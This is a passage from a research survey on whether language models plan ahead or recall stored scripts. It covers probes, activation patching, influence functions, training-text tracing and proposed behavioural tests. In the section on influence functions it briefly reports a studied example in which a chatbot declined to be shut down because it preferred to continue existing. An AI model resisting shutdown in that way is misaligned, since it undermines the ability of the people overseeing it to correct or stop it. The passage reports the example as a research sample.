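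After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With $s$ added, it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether the middle of the second line led to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, so that nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme, and asked the models to complete what was left. All the models still supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under a changed rhyme led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. The models also adjusted "a" and "an" when the researchers changed the upcoming noun. Maar and colleagues call this kind of preparation a universal mechanism, though a weaker one in small models.

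The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept boosting the new sound while the model completed the line, so the model had another way to reach the rhyme and the middle words mattered less. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed some. Maar and colleagues' test isolates the middle words better, but even a small tendency to write about light before an "-ight" rhyme would be enough to beat chance.

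### Reading the rhyme and using it

In most of the models, Maar and colleagues intervened at the last word of the first line. If that word is "wing", changing its activations is close to replacing "wing" in the prompt. The intervention shows that the rhyme affects the next line, but a model could produce this effect by looking back at the word whenever it needed the sound. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must come from elsewhere in the network.

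Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined both positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They began with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. Probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at later positions, and this advantage was clear in the largest model of each family.

They then tested whether the models used this information with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, one run might start with "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the other with the same line ending in "fear". Both continue with "and hoped that". If copying the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run makes it end with "someone would appear", those activations affect the rhyme.

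The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations at one position in all layers.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7 per cent at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information there. When the researchers patched one layer of Gemma at a time, patching the last word had a strong effect in the early layers, but around layer 30 of 62 that effect dropped and the effect of patching the line break rose. Five attention heads did most of the copying between the two positions. The other models continued to depend on the rhyme word, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break in several of them.

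These results come from only five pairs of lines. The peak effect of a single layer at Gemma's line break was 63 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 48 to 78. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, so Gemma-3-27B is not the only model with such a mechanism. The patching experiment tests the forward condition but not the backward one, because the prompts already contained the start of the second line and the score counted only the rhyme.

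A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, because the probe learns any pattern that helps it predict the later word. If a story is set beside a pond, the model's activations will reflect the pond, and a probe may learn that ducks often appear in such stories. It could then predict "duck" before the network had selected that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, even though the model would not need to plan them.

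Hanna and Ameisen also tested this with real stories, giving several models the first sentence of a story and asking for another sentence that introduced an animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe could predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at that point with ones from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the other story's animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually the animal did not change. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox". Many other animals would have fitted that description, so the model could write it without choosing the fox in advance.

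### Preparing for code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built a procedure that counts a feature as planning only if there is evidence that the model uses it. The feature must promote a word that the model will write later, and suppressing it early must remove that word and change both the next word and at least one other word in between. A feature that affects the later word only just before the model writes it counts as improvisation.

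They gave the first line of the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the requirements. Features for sounds and for the idea of compulsion seemed to combine at the last moment to select "habit". Claude and Gemma both found a rhyme for the same line, apparently by different processes, but a reader could not have known this from the finished couplets.

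The researchers also applied the procedure to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma had solved. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, leaving the rest undecided. In some undecided cases, the later word already appeared in the prompt, or suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

One task was to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark, the second item in each pair. A usual way to do this in Python is

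`sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

where the 1 stands for the second item, because Python counts from zero. As the model was about to write the comma after `marks`, a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The comma is needed only if something follows it, so the model had prepared for the rest of the expression.

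That is a planning representation by any reasonable standard, but it does not show that the model worked out how to sort the list. Programmers have written this expression, or one very like it, many times, and a model that recalled it as a unit would also represent the "1" early and need the comma. Suppressing a feature can show that the model prepared for a later step, but recalling a script involves such preparation too.

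A model can also prepare to write the wrong thing. The version of Gemma without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. When asked to form the largest number from a set of digits, it prepared to write "max" and never sorted the digits.

### An agent's map and its moves

Moving through a grid is more like acting in a kitchen than writing verse is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study with the useless key, also compared an agent's moves with what probes could decode from its activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which received the full grid as text and moved one square at a time.

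A probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within about two squares on average but was poor at finding walls. This gave the researchers a rough map of each position, which they used to work out the best move. Of the agent's moves that were not the best on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were the best on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, and that the agent was still pursuing its goal.

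This is plausible, but there are only four possible moves, so some mistakes would look sensible on almost any inaccurate map. Overall, the decoded maps also explained the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were the best on the decoded map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real one. The researchers suggest that their method may have been too strict, because it assigned the agent and the goal to single squares when the activations indicated only a rough area.

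Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Using activations recorded after the agent had reasoned in writing, it got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time. It predicted longer sequences better from activations recorded before the reasoning, but even then it got the first five moves all right only 7.3 per cent of the time, and the first seven 3.8 per cent. Random guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand attempts, so the activations contain some information about later moves. But random guessing is a weak comparison, because a probe that had learned only the rough direction of the goal, and that agents often keep going straight, would easily beat it.

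The study provides less evidence about whether the agent uses its map. The researchers copied in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the grid squares in the prompt or just before the agent gave its move. Replacing everything at the grid squares is nearly the same as giving the agent a different grid, and replacing everything just before the move is close to replacing the answer. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The researchers call the causal link an open problem.

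### From one word to many steps

A planned rhyme is a single word, usually fewer than ten words away, whereas making coffee takes several actions, each of which changes what is possible next. For ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Rhymes may be an unusually favourable case, because the poem's form fixes both the word's position and its sound.

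In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) measured how many steps models can plan without writing any down. The models had to find a path through a network of connected points, and training rewarded only the final answer. Tiny models learned to plan up to three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples in the prompt. This task is much closer to real planning than choosing an article is, because the model has to combine connections to reach a goal. But the plans are very short, and an enormous increase in model size added only a few steps.

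Written reasoning gives models a separate way to plan, and they have used it to solve formal problems with plans of hundreds of steps. The model can write down an intermediate state, reread it and work out the next step, so it never needs to hold the whole plan in its activations. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found limited foresight in the activations during such reasoning. For each of the next two tokens, a probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time, but accuracy declined for later tokens, except on tasks with a regular structure. This fits the idea that models build much of a long plan as they write it, though a probe can miss information that a network uses.

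In AntGPT's six goal changes, the model listed its actions without reasoning in writing first. Any planning had to happen inside the network or through the actions it had already listed. The model could have chosen a sensible next action 20 times without representing the finished job.

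## Looking for the procedure in the training text

If a model recalls a procedure, it must have learned that procedure from its training text. If the recall is verbatim, the text contains the same steps in the same words. Most companies keep their training text private, but a few groups publish theirs. Researchers can search the published text for passages that match a model's output, or estimate how much each document contributed to that output.

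### Matching word for word

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of that text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a sorted index to do this in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

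OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training text. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which are usually long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each. For example, it traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In a maths answer, the line where the model worked out the number of ways to choose four things from ten was also in the training text.

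OLMoTrace is less suited to plans, because a match can't run past a full stop or a line break. If a model recited a recipe with seven steps, the tool could at best match each step separately, and the user would have to check whether one document contained them all in the same order. Ordinary steps are also hard to trace, because thousands of pages probably contain an instruction like "fill the kettle". OLMoTrace might discard the phrase as too common, or show ten random pages that don't include the source.

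Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with changed variable names. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens but much worse than another method on fragments of more than 15, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many programs share. It could miss a source in the same way if a model wrote "cup" where the source had "mug".

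### Recipes in other words

People can recognise a step even when the wording differs. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) had the model Mixtral write recipes for 20 dishes. Seven annotators then looked for each ingredient and action on 18 web pages about the same dish. The pages stood in for Mixtral's training text, which is not public.

The annotators found the action on the page in the same words in 34 per cent of their judgements about actions, and in different words in another 25 per cent. A search for exact wording would therefore have missed about two fifths of these matches.

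Any five pages on a dish together contained nearly all the ingredients Mixtral listed for it. Only eight of the 247 ingredients never appeared in Mixtral's exact wording, and searching for each of these by name found a suitable recipe. Kvapil and Fajčík conjecture that Mixtral uses only ingredients it saw in training. But a web search would probably find a recipe for chocolate mousse with whole milk even if someone had come up with the idea on their own.

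Of the 29 actions that never appeared in the same words, 12 came from the recipe for fettuccine Alfredo. All 18 pages used ready-made pasta, whereas Mixtral's recipe included steps for making the pasta. The model may well have combined a pasta recipe with a sauce recipe. If so, the whole sequence need not appear on any page about the finished dish.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) automated the search for paraphrases in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They converted the training text of the small SmolLM models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, and looked for the passages closest to each output. This method can find a paraphrase that shares no long phrase with its source.

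Close matches in meaning don't prove recall, though. Correct solutions to school maths problems were closer to the training text than correct answers to general questions, which Davydov and colleagues attribute to the limited number of ways to write a valid solution. The number of ways to make tea is also limited, so a model that worked out the steps from scratch would still produce something very close to existing instructions.

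Failing to find a single matching document doesn't rule out recall by goal either. People seldom write out a familiar routine in full, so the script may not exist as a passage anywhere. It would still be recall by goal if a model pieced the script together from thousands of partial mentions, stored it and later expressed it in different words.

### Estimating the influence of a document

A second method doesn't depend on wording. It asks how the probability of an answer would change if the model had trained with a particular document added or removed. Researchers could find out exactly by training the model again for each document, but that is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the change from the finished model:

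$$\mathcal{I}(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})^{\top}\,\Delta\theta(x), \qquad \Delta\theta(x) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $L(x,\theta)$ is the model's error in predicting document $x$. The term $\Delta\theta(x)$ estimates how the parameters would shift if $x$ had more weight in training. The matrix $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters, which determines how far they would move. The first factor describes how such a shift would change the logarithm of the answer's probability.

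Suppose only two parameters mattered, and giving a tea recipe more weight in training would raise the first by 0.2 and lower the second by 0.1. If the log-probability of "take a tea bag" rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 per unit of the second, the recipe's influence is $3 \times 0.2 + (-1) \times (-0.1) = 0.7$. An increase of 0.7 in log-probability would roughly double the probability, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$.

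With billions of parameters, $H$ is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In one example, a chatbot declined to be shut down because it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts, including one about Anglican bishops, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but little else. For the largest model, the most influential texts included one about a man close to death in a desert and a scene with the computer Hal from a science fiction novel. These shared a theme with the answer but few of its words, so OLMoTrace would probably have missed the connection.

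### Facts and worked answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare remembering a fact with working out an answer. They ranked by influence 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the training text of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 maths questions with written working. The smaller model did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

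The 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the maths questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero, even though Ruis and colleagues also counted answers whose steps came from separate documents.

The influential documents for the maths questions often showed how to solve the problem instead. Formulas or programs for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that worked for any two points.

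A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas most factual questions showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording was the cause, the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the maths ones but needed no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, although some of the original effect seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

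The absence of worked answers is less informative for the slope and equation questions than for the arithmetic ones. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps further down the ranking, so the models had seen such answers without relying on them much. For the slope and equation questions, they found answers to only three steps. If the sample contained few of those answers, few could have ranked highly. The sample was also a small part of the training text, and the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple maths, which seems right, at least for subtracting small numbers.

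### Checking the estimates

Influence scores are themselves uncertain. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 160 billion training tokens of a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the passages stating a fact were often not the ones that most affected the model's answer. Keyword search was better than influence scores at finding passages that stated the fact, but influence scores were better at finding passages that made the answer more likely when the model trained on them for one more step. Some of these passages only made a common name or type of answer more probable.

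In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the scores by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether those sentences had high scores. Among the ten top-ranked sentences, the share with the right feature reached 86 per cent for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30 per cent for pronouns like "himself" and 35 per cent for facts. Many of the others were indirectly relevant, such as sentences that named Paris without mentioning France.

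An answer could therefore have influenced the Cohere models without ranking highly, which weakens the finding that worked answers were absent. The finding about methods is stronger, because slope formulas appeared for many different questions. Ruis and colleagues also tested their scores on a fine-tuned model. Its accuracy fell more when they removed the most influential training documents and retrained it than when they removed the same number at random.

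### A method and a script

By "procedural knowledge", Ruis and colleagues mean knowledge of a method that applies to many cases. The slope of a line through $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ is

$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}.$$

A document that gives the slope formula can help a model find that the slope between (1, 3) and (4, 9) is 2, even if the document contains neither the points nor the answer. A script for making tea is much narrower because it lists the steps of one activity. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes describing a real-world procedure, such as replacing a kitchen tap, from carrying out a reasoning strategy.

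Yet the slope method always has the same steps, two subtractions and a division, so the model has to insert the right numbers but not choose or order the steps. Schank's restaurant script likewise has roles for new customers and waitresses to fill. The study is good evidence that the models did not simply look up finished answers, but little evidence that they could find a new sequence of actions when the usual one fails, as the locked cupboard would require.

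### More copies of the same instructions

How2Everything also tested the effect of training text directly. Chang and colleagues took two OLMo models near the end of training and trained them further on web pages with instructions, repeating some pages up to ten times and using others only once. They then gave the models the goals and resources from these pages and asked for the steps. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, judged whether each procedure contained a mistake or omission that would prevent success. It agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.5 per cent of the time.

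The table shows the results as perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the original page. A perplexity of 10 is roughly like choosing among ten equally likely words each time, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Copies of the page | Perplexity, 7 billion | Sound procedures, 7 billion | Perplexity, 32 billion | Sound procedures, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 14.0% | 8.0 | 33.3% |
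| 1 | 8.5 | 17.3% | 6.0 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 6.1 | 15.8% | 3.5 | 39.4% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 15.7% | 1.4 | 38.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 16.5% | 1.2 | 37.9% |

After seeing ten copies of the pages, the models could predict them almost perfectly, but they wrote sound procedures slightly less often than after one copy. Verbatim recall evidently contributed little to the procedures they wrote. The models had apparently memorised the text but could not retrieve it when given a reworded goal and turn it into a short list of steps.

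This doesn't count against recall by goal in general, because both models had already learned from a vast amount of other text, which probably included instructions for many of the same tasks. They could have used scripts from that text even for pages with no copies in this stage of training.

### Tracing AntGPT's forecasts

Zhao and colleagues started from the premise that language models have learned from recipes and how-to guides. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training text, so testing whether the forecasts draw on such guides would require a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo. The first step would be to repeat the six goal changes on that model and check that its forecasts also follow the goal.

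How2Everything is a better starting point than a word-for-word search, which would be of little use because few people write instructions as "take saw, cut wood, put sandpaper". It extracted 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web pages and recorded the goal, any resources and the steps for each. One could reduce these steps to verbs and nouns and check whether a forecast follows the same order. The comparison would also need procedures for other goals, because "take" and "put" occur in nearly all of them.

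Influence functions could then show which documents matter for the switch between goals. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a document's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. For a goal change, one could do the same with two prompts:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(x) = \mathcal{I}(x;\, \text{take hammer} \mid \text{build a house}) - \mathcal{I}(x;\, \text{take hammer} \mid \text{construction site}).$$

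If the model recalls a script by goal, the documents with the highest values should mostly describe building houses. If it uses an action model, documents about what hammers and nails do should also have high values, and they should influence forecasts for other goals that involve these tools, much as one formula helped with many slope questions. Forecasts that share words would have some influential documents in common anyway, so the test would need controls like those in the maths study.

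The most direct test would be to remove all accounts of an activity from the training text, retrain the model and see whether it can still predict the steps. But knowledge is hard to remove. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that supported particular facts from Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the original text fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The script for making tea would be even harder to remove, because traces of it appear in many novels and diaries as well as in instructions.

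## What would count as evidence of planning or of recall

No one can easily remove a script from a trained model, so researchers usually have to judge from its predictions whether it used one. For a goal change, the reasoning from prediction to planning goes roughly like this:

1. The predicted actions changed when the goal changed.
2. The new goal caused the change.
3. The new actions suit the new goal.
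4. So the model planned towards the goal.

### Where the argument fails

Repeat runs and a reworded version of the old goal can show whether the new goal caused the change in the prediction. Zhao and colleagues used neither for the six pairs in AntGPT, but the new goal very probably caused the change in the clearer pairs.

The claim that the new actions suit the goal may mean only that people associate such actions with the goal, as they associate hammering with building a house. Or it may mean, more strongly, that the person could carry out the actions in this situation and get closer to the goal. A list of plausible actions establishes only the weaker claim. According to Cao and colleagues, most action-anticipation systems generate actions directly and never check whether they are feasible in the scene.

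Predicting actions that would work shows that the model planned only if a model recalling a script would have predicted something else. In an ordinary kitchen, a model recalling a script would also predict actions that work, because the usual steps for making coffee work there, but its predictions can differ from a planner's where those steps fail.

### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. If planning and recall by goal are the only candidates, then after a result $E$

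$$\frac{P(\text{planning}\mid E)}{P(\text{recall}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{planning})}{P(E\mid \text{recall})}\times\frac{P(\text{planning})}{P(\text{recall})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the result is under planning than under recall. The probabilities in the table are only illustrative. The last column is for someone who initially considers planning and recall equally likely. In the rule change, the kettle locks the cupboard.

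| Result | Probability if the model plans | Probability if it recalls by goal | Likelihood ratio | Probability of planning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible new prediction after a goal change | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Correct plan after a rule change | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
| Wrong plan after a rule change | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 30% |

Sensible predictions after a goal change are weak evidence of planning. Ten of them would raise the probability of planning to only 63 per cent, while two correct plans after rule changes would raise it above 99 per cent. Both figures assume that the results are independent, which would be false if the kitchens were all alike. A wrong plan after a rule change is evidence against planning, but it is weaker than the evidence a correct plan gives for it, because planners make mistakes too.

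The rule change's value as evidence depends heavily on the 0.05. Many people take out a tea bag before they switch on the kettle. If a model's ordinary tea routine puts the tea bag first in a fifth of runs, it will produce the right order that often without considering the lock. The likelihood ratio then falls from 12 to 3, and the probability of planning from 92 to 75 per cent. Researchers can estimate this number by running the same kitchen without the lock and counting how often the tea bag comes first.

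Rule changes also deserve more weight for a theoretical reason. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem about agents with many goals with an earlier result about agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that adapting requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, suppose a kettle's light and heating element come on together when someone presses the switch. An agent can reach all its goals if it knows that pressing the switch turns on both. If the bulb breaks, the agent also needs to know whether the light causes the heating.

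### The tests compared

The table lists the main tests and the explanations that a good result could exclude.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | What a good result can exclude | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntGPT's goal changes | Stated goal | Observed actions | None of the four explanations, only that the model ignores the goal | 6 pairs of forecasts |
| Replayed requests to a base station | Operator's request | Random draws | None of the four, only chance | 100 cases |
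| PlaSma's rewritten plans | Added condition | Goal and old plan | Recall by goal, unless a script exists for the condition | 300 plans per model |
| CogEval's reward changes | Rewards | Connections between places | Repeating the old route | 6 maps |
| CogEval's route changes | Connections between places | Rewards | Relying on where each route used to lead | 6 maps |
| Renamed planning problems | Names | Structure and rules | Recall that depends on familiar words | 360 problems |
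| CoPE's constraints | One added sentence | Rest of the problem | Verbatim recall and recall by goal, if the usual plan breaks the constraint | 200 constraints |
| Rhymes injected into Claude 3.5 Haiku | Internal features for the rhyme word | Prompt | None of the four, only that the model chooses each rhyme at the last moment | 25 poems |
| Influence of training documents on maths answers | Nothing | Model and questions | Looking up finished answers | 40 maths questions per model |

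The example counts are not directly comparable. For instance, the 360 planning problems come from only eight domains, and AntGPT's six pairs are published illustrations, not a random sample. None of the tests fully rules out that a model recalls a script and adapts it.

### When a planner fails

A model that plans may still fail a test because it lacks another skill the test requires. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study of the agent with the useless key, warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. A model may also fail to use a skill it has.

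Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They measured how well a model performs each part of a task on its own and used this to estimate how well it could do the whole. Their score is

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

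where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random choices and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best result that the model's measured abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height, so measuring several times helped. In a separate task, the researchers asked only for the height of one block. They then simulated which towers a model with those measurement errors would choose. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 18 and the model's own towers 17, the model would score two thirds, because its towers gained 2 of the possible 3 centimetres over random ones.

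Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more often, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but they did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

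A model like this could fail the locked cupboard test even though it can work out what the lock does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. If a model doesn't understand how the parts fit together, a low score may reflect poor planning. They found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. They ran the tests in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. The scores are therefore out of date, but the method could be used on current models.

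A stored plan can also come from good planning in the past. Someone may carefully work out the best route to the office and then follow it without thinking for years. If they drive up to a closed road one morning, they are relying on memory, but they evidently can plan. Similarly, a language model might work out a sound plan early in its answer and fail to revise it once the lock is mentioned.

Even a system that plans every choice can appear habitual. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated the spoiled food test with a learner that has no habits and always works out where its actions lead before choosing. But it also sorts its experiences into contexts, each with its own action model, and tends to infer a new context when something very surprising happens.

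The simulated learner pressed a lever for food in either 30 or 60 trials, and the researchers then paired the food with illness. Each group had 20 runs. After 30 training trials, the learner pressed less than a control group that had experienced the food and the illness separately. After 60, the difference was no longer significant. Longer training had made the illness more surprising, so the learner more often assigned it to a new context. When it returned to the lever, it used the action model from the old context, in which the food was still pleasant.

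The learner did refuse the food when it was available without the lever, because that situation resembled the one in which it had become ill. A language model might similarly pass a comprehension check by answering that the kettle locks the cupboard, yet fail to use that fact when it writes the steps for tea. No one has shown that language models fail in this way, but researchers can make it less likely by stating the rule as part of the scene. They can also ask about the cupboard partway through the plan, just after the person switches on the kettle.

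Garrett and colleagues say that rule changes are harder to explain with their account. If the lever stops producing food and the learner infers a new context, it has no reason to expect food from pressing there, so it should press less. Continued pressing after a rule change is therefore better evidence of habit than continued pressing after the food has lost its value.

### Is a repaired script a plan?

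Two people could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it planning. If the model retrieves the tea script and moves one step, for example, those who call this planning can point to CHEF, which had to work out why its recipe produced soggy broccoli, and to the proof that adapting a plan is in general as hard as making one.

Those who disagree can reply that many repairs need no action model. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words and swapping pronouns. If someone typed "You don't agree with me", it could reply "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" The program adapted its reply to the input without representing anything about disagreement. A language model that inserts a glove wherever something is hot may also be doing little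 more than matching key words.

The two sides seem to have different repairs in mind. When a model repairs a recipe by following the effects of one action to a later step, that part is planning in the sense used here, even if the rest of the recipe came from memory. Replacing a word with another that often goes with it is not planning.

To test whether a model repairs a plan by associating words or by tracing effects, researchers could vary the number of steps between the changed action and the step it affects. The new rule should not mention the affected step. A model that relies on word associations should do badly even when the two are close together. A model that traces effects should do well when they are close and get worse as it has more steps to trace. To check that the length of the plan does not cause this decline, researchers could also give the model equally long plans that need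 no repair.

### A machine with every answer

Block also imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Its answers are always sensible, but in his view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

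A similar machine could store a valid plan for every combination of situation, goal and rule, and so pass every behavioural test without planning anything. If such a machine is a serious possibility, behaviour alone cannot show whether a language model plans.

The machine would have to be enormous. Block roughly estimates that there are about $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. That is a fair reply in a debate about the definition of intelligence, but the question here is about particular language models, whose storage is limited.

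The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's point as a matter of logic. He argues that behaviour can still rule out such a machine with near certainty if testers choose their questions at random and the machine's storage is limited. Suppose a model solves more than three quarters of $k$ problems drawn at random from a large set. If it could solve no more than half of the whole set, the probability of doing so well would be less than

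$$e^{-k/16}.$$

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 problems and about 1 in 270,000 for 200. The problems must be chosen at random, because a model could do well on a few well-known examples and badly on the rest.

A high score on a large enough set of problems rules out a stored answer for each one. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine that relies on stored replies could sustain a conversation at speaking speed. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. The limit is about 27 seconds even at the unrealistic density of one bit per Planck volume, an extremely small unit used in physics.

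Kitchen problems can also have too many variations for a model to store a plan for each. Choosing ten unusual rules from a list of 100 gives about 17 trillion combinations. At 100 bytes per plan, a complete table would take up about 1,700 terabytes, whereas a model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up two terabytes. The table could be much smaller if most rules didn't affect the plan, so the problems must be ones where most rules do. It could also be smaller if it stored general facts, such as that nobody can take things out of a locked cupboard, but with enough of these facts it would contain an action model.

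This argument rules out a pure look-up table, but not a mixture of stored plans and repairs. Block suggests that a machine with a smaller store and some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well in conversation as most people. For language models, a mixture is much more plausible than a complete table. Behavioural tests can probably show whether a language model uses an action model, but they are worse at showing whether it built a plan from scratch or repaired an old one. Interventions inside the network could help. For example, researchers could suppress the features that represent the lock and see whether the tea bag returns to its usual place in the plan.

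### A test that crosses goals and rules

A better test would change the goal and the rules separately and together. Suppose the tea bags are in a cupboard, the coffee is on the counter, and switching on the kettle locks the cupboard. The lock matters if the person wants tea but not if they want coffee. The prompt states what each action requires and changes, and that the person knows all of this. Each kitchen then has six versions:

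- The person wants a cup of tea, and there is no unusual rule.
- The person wants "some tea", and there is no unusual rule.
- The person wants coffee, and there is no unusual rule.
- The person wants tea, and the kettle locks the tea cupboard.
- The person wants coffee, and the kettle locks the tea cupboard.
- The person wants tea, and the kettle locks an empty cupboard.

A computer program would generate 100 such problems with different objects, goals and rules. It would pair them at random to get combinations unlikely to appear in any text, such as an oven that locks a drawer or a tap that turns off a lamp. It would also discard problems in which the usual plan still works despite the rule meant to prevent it. With 20 runs of each version, a model would write 12,000 plans. The plan checker VAL would test each one, and the researchers would count how many failures were the usual plan.

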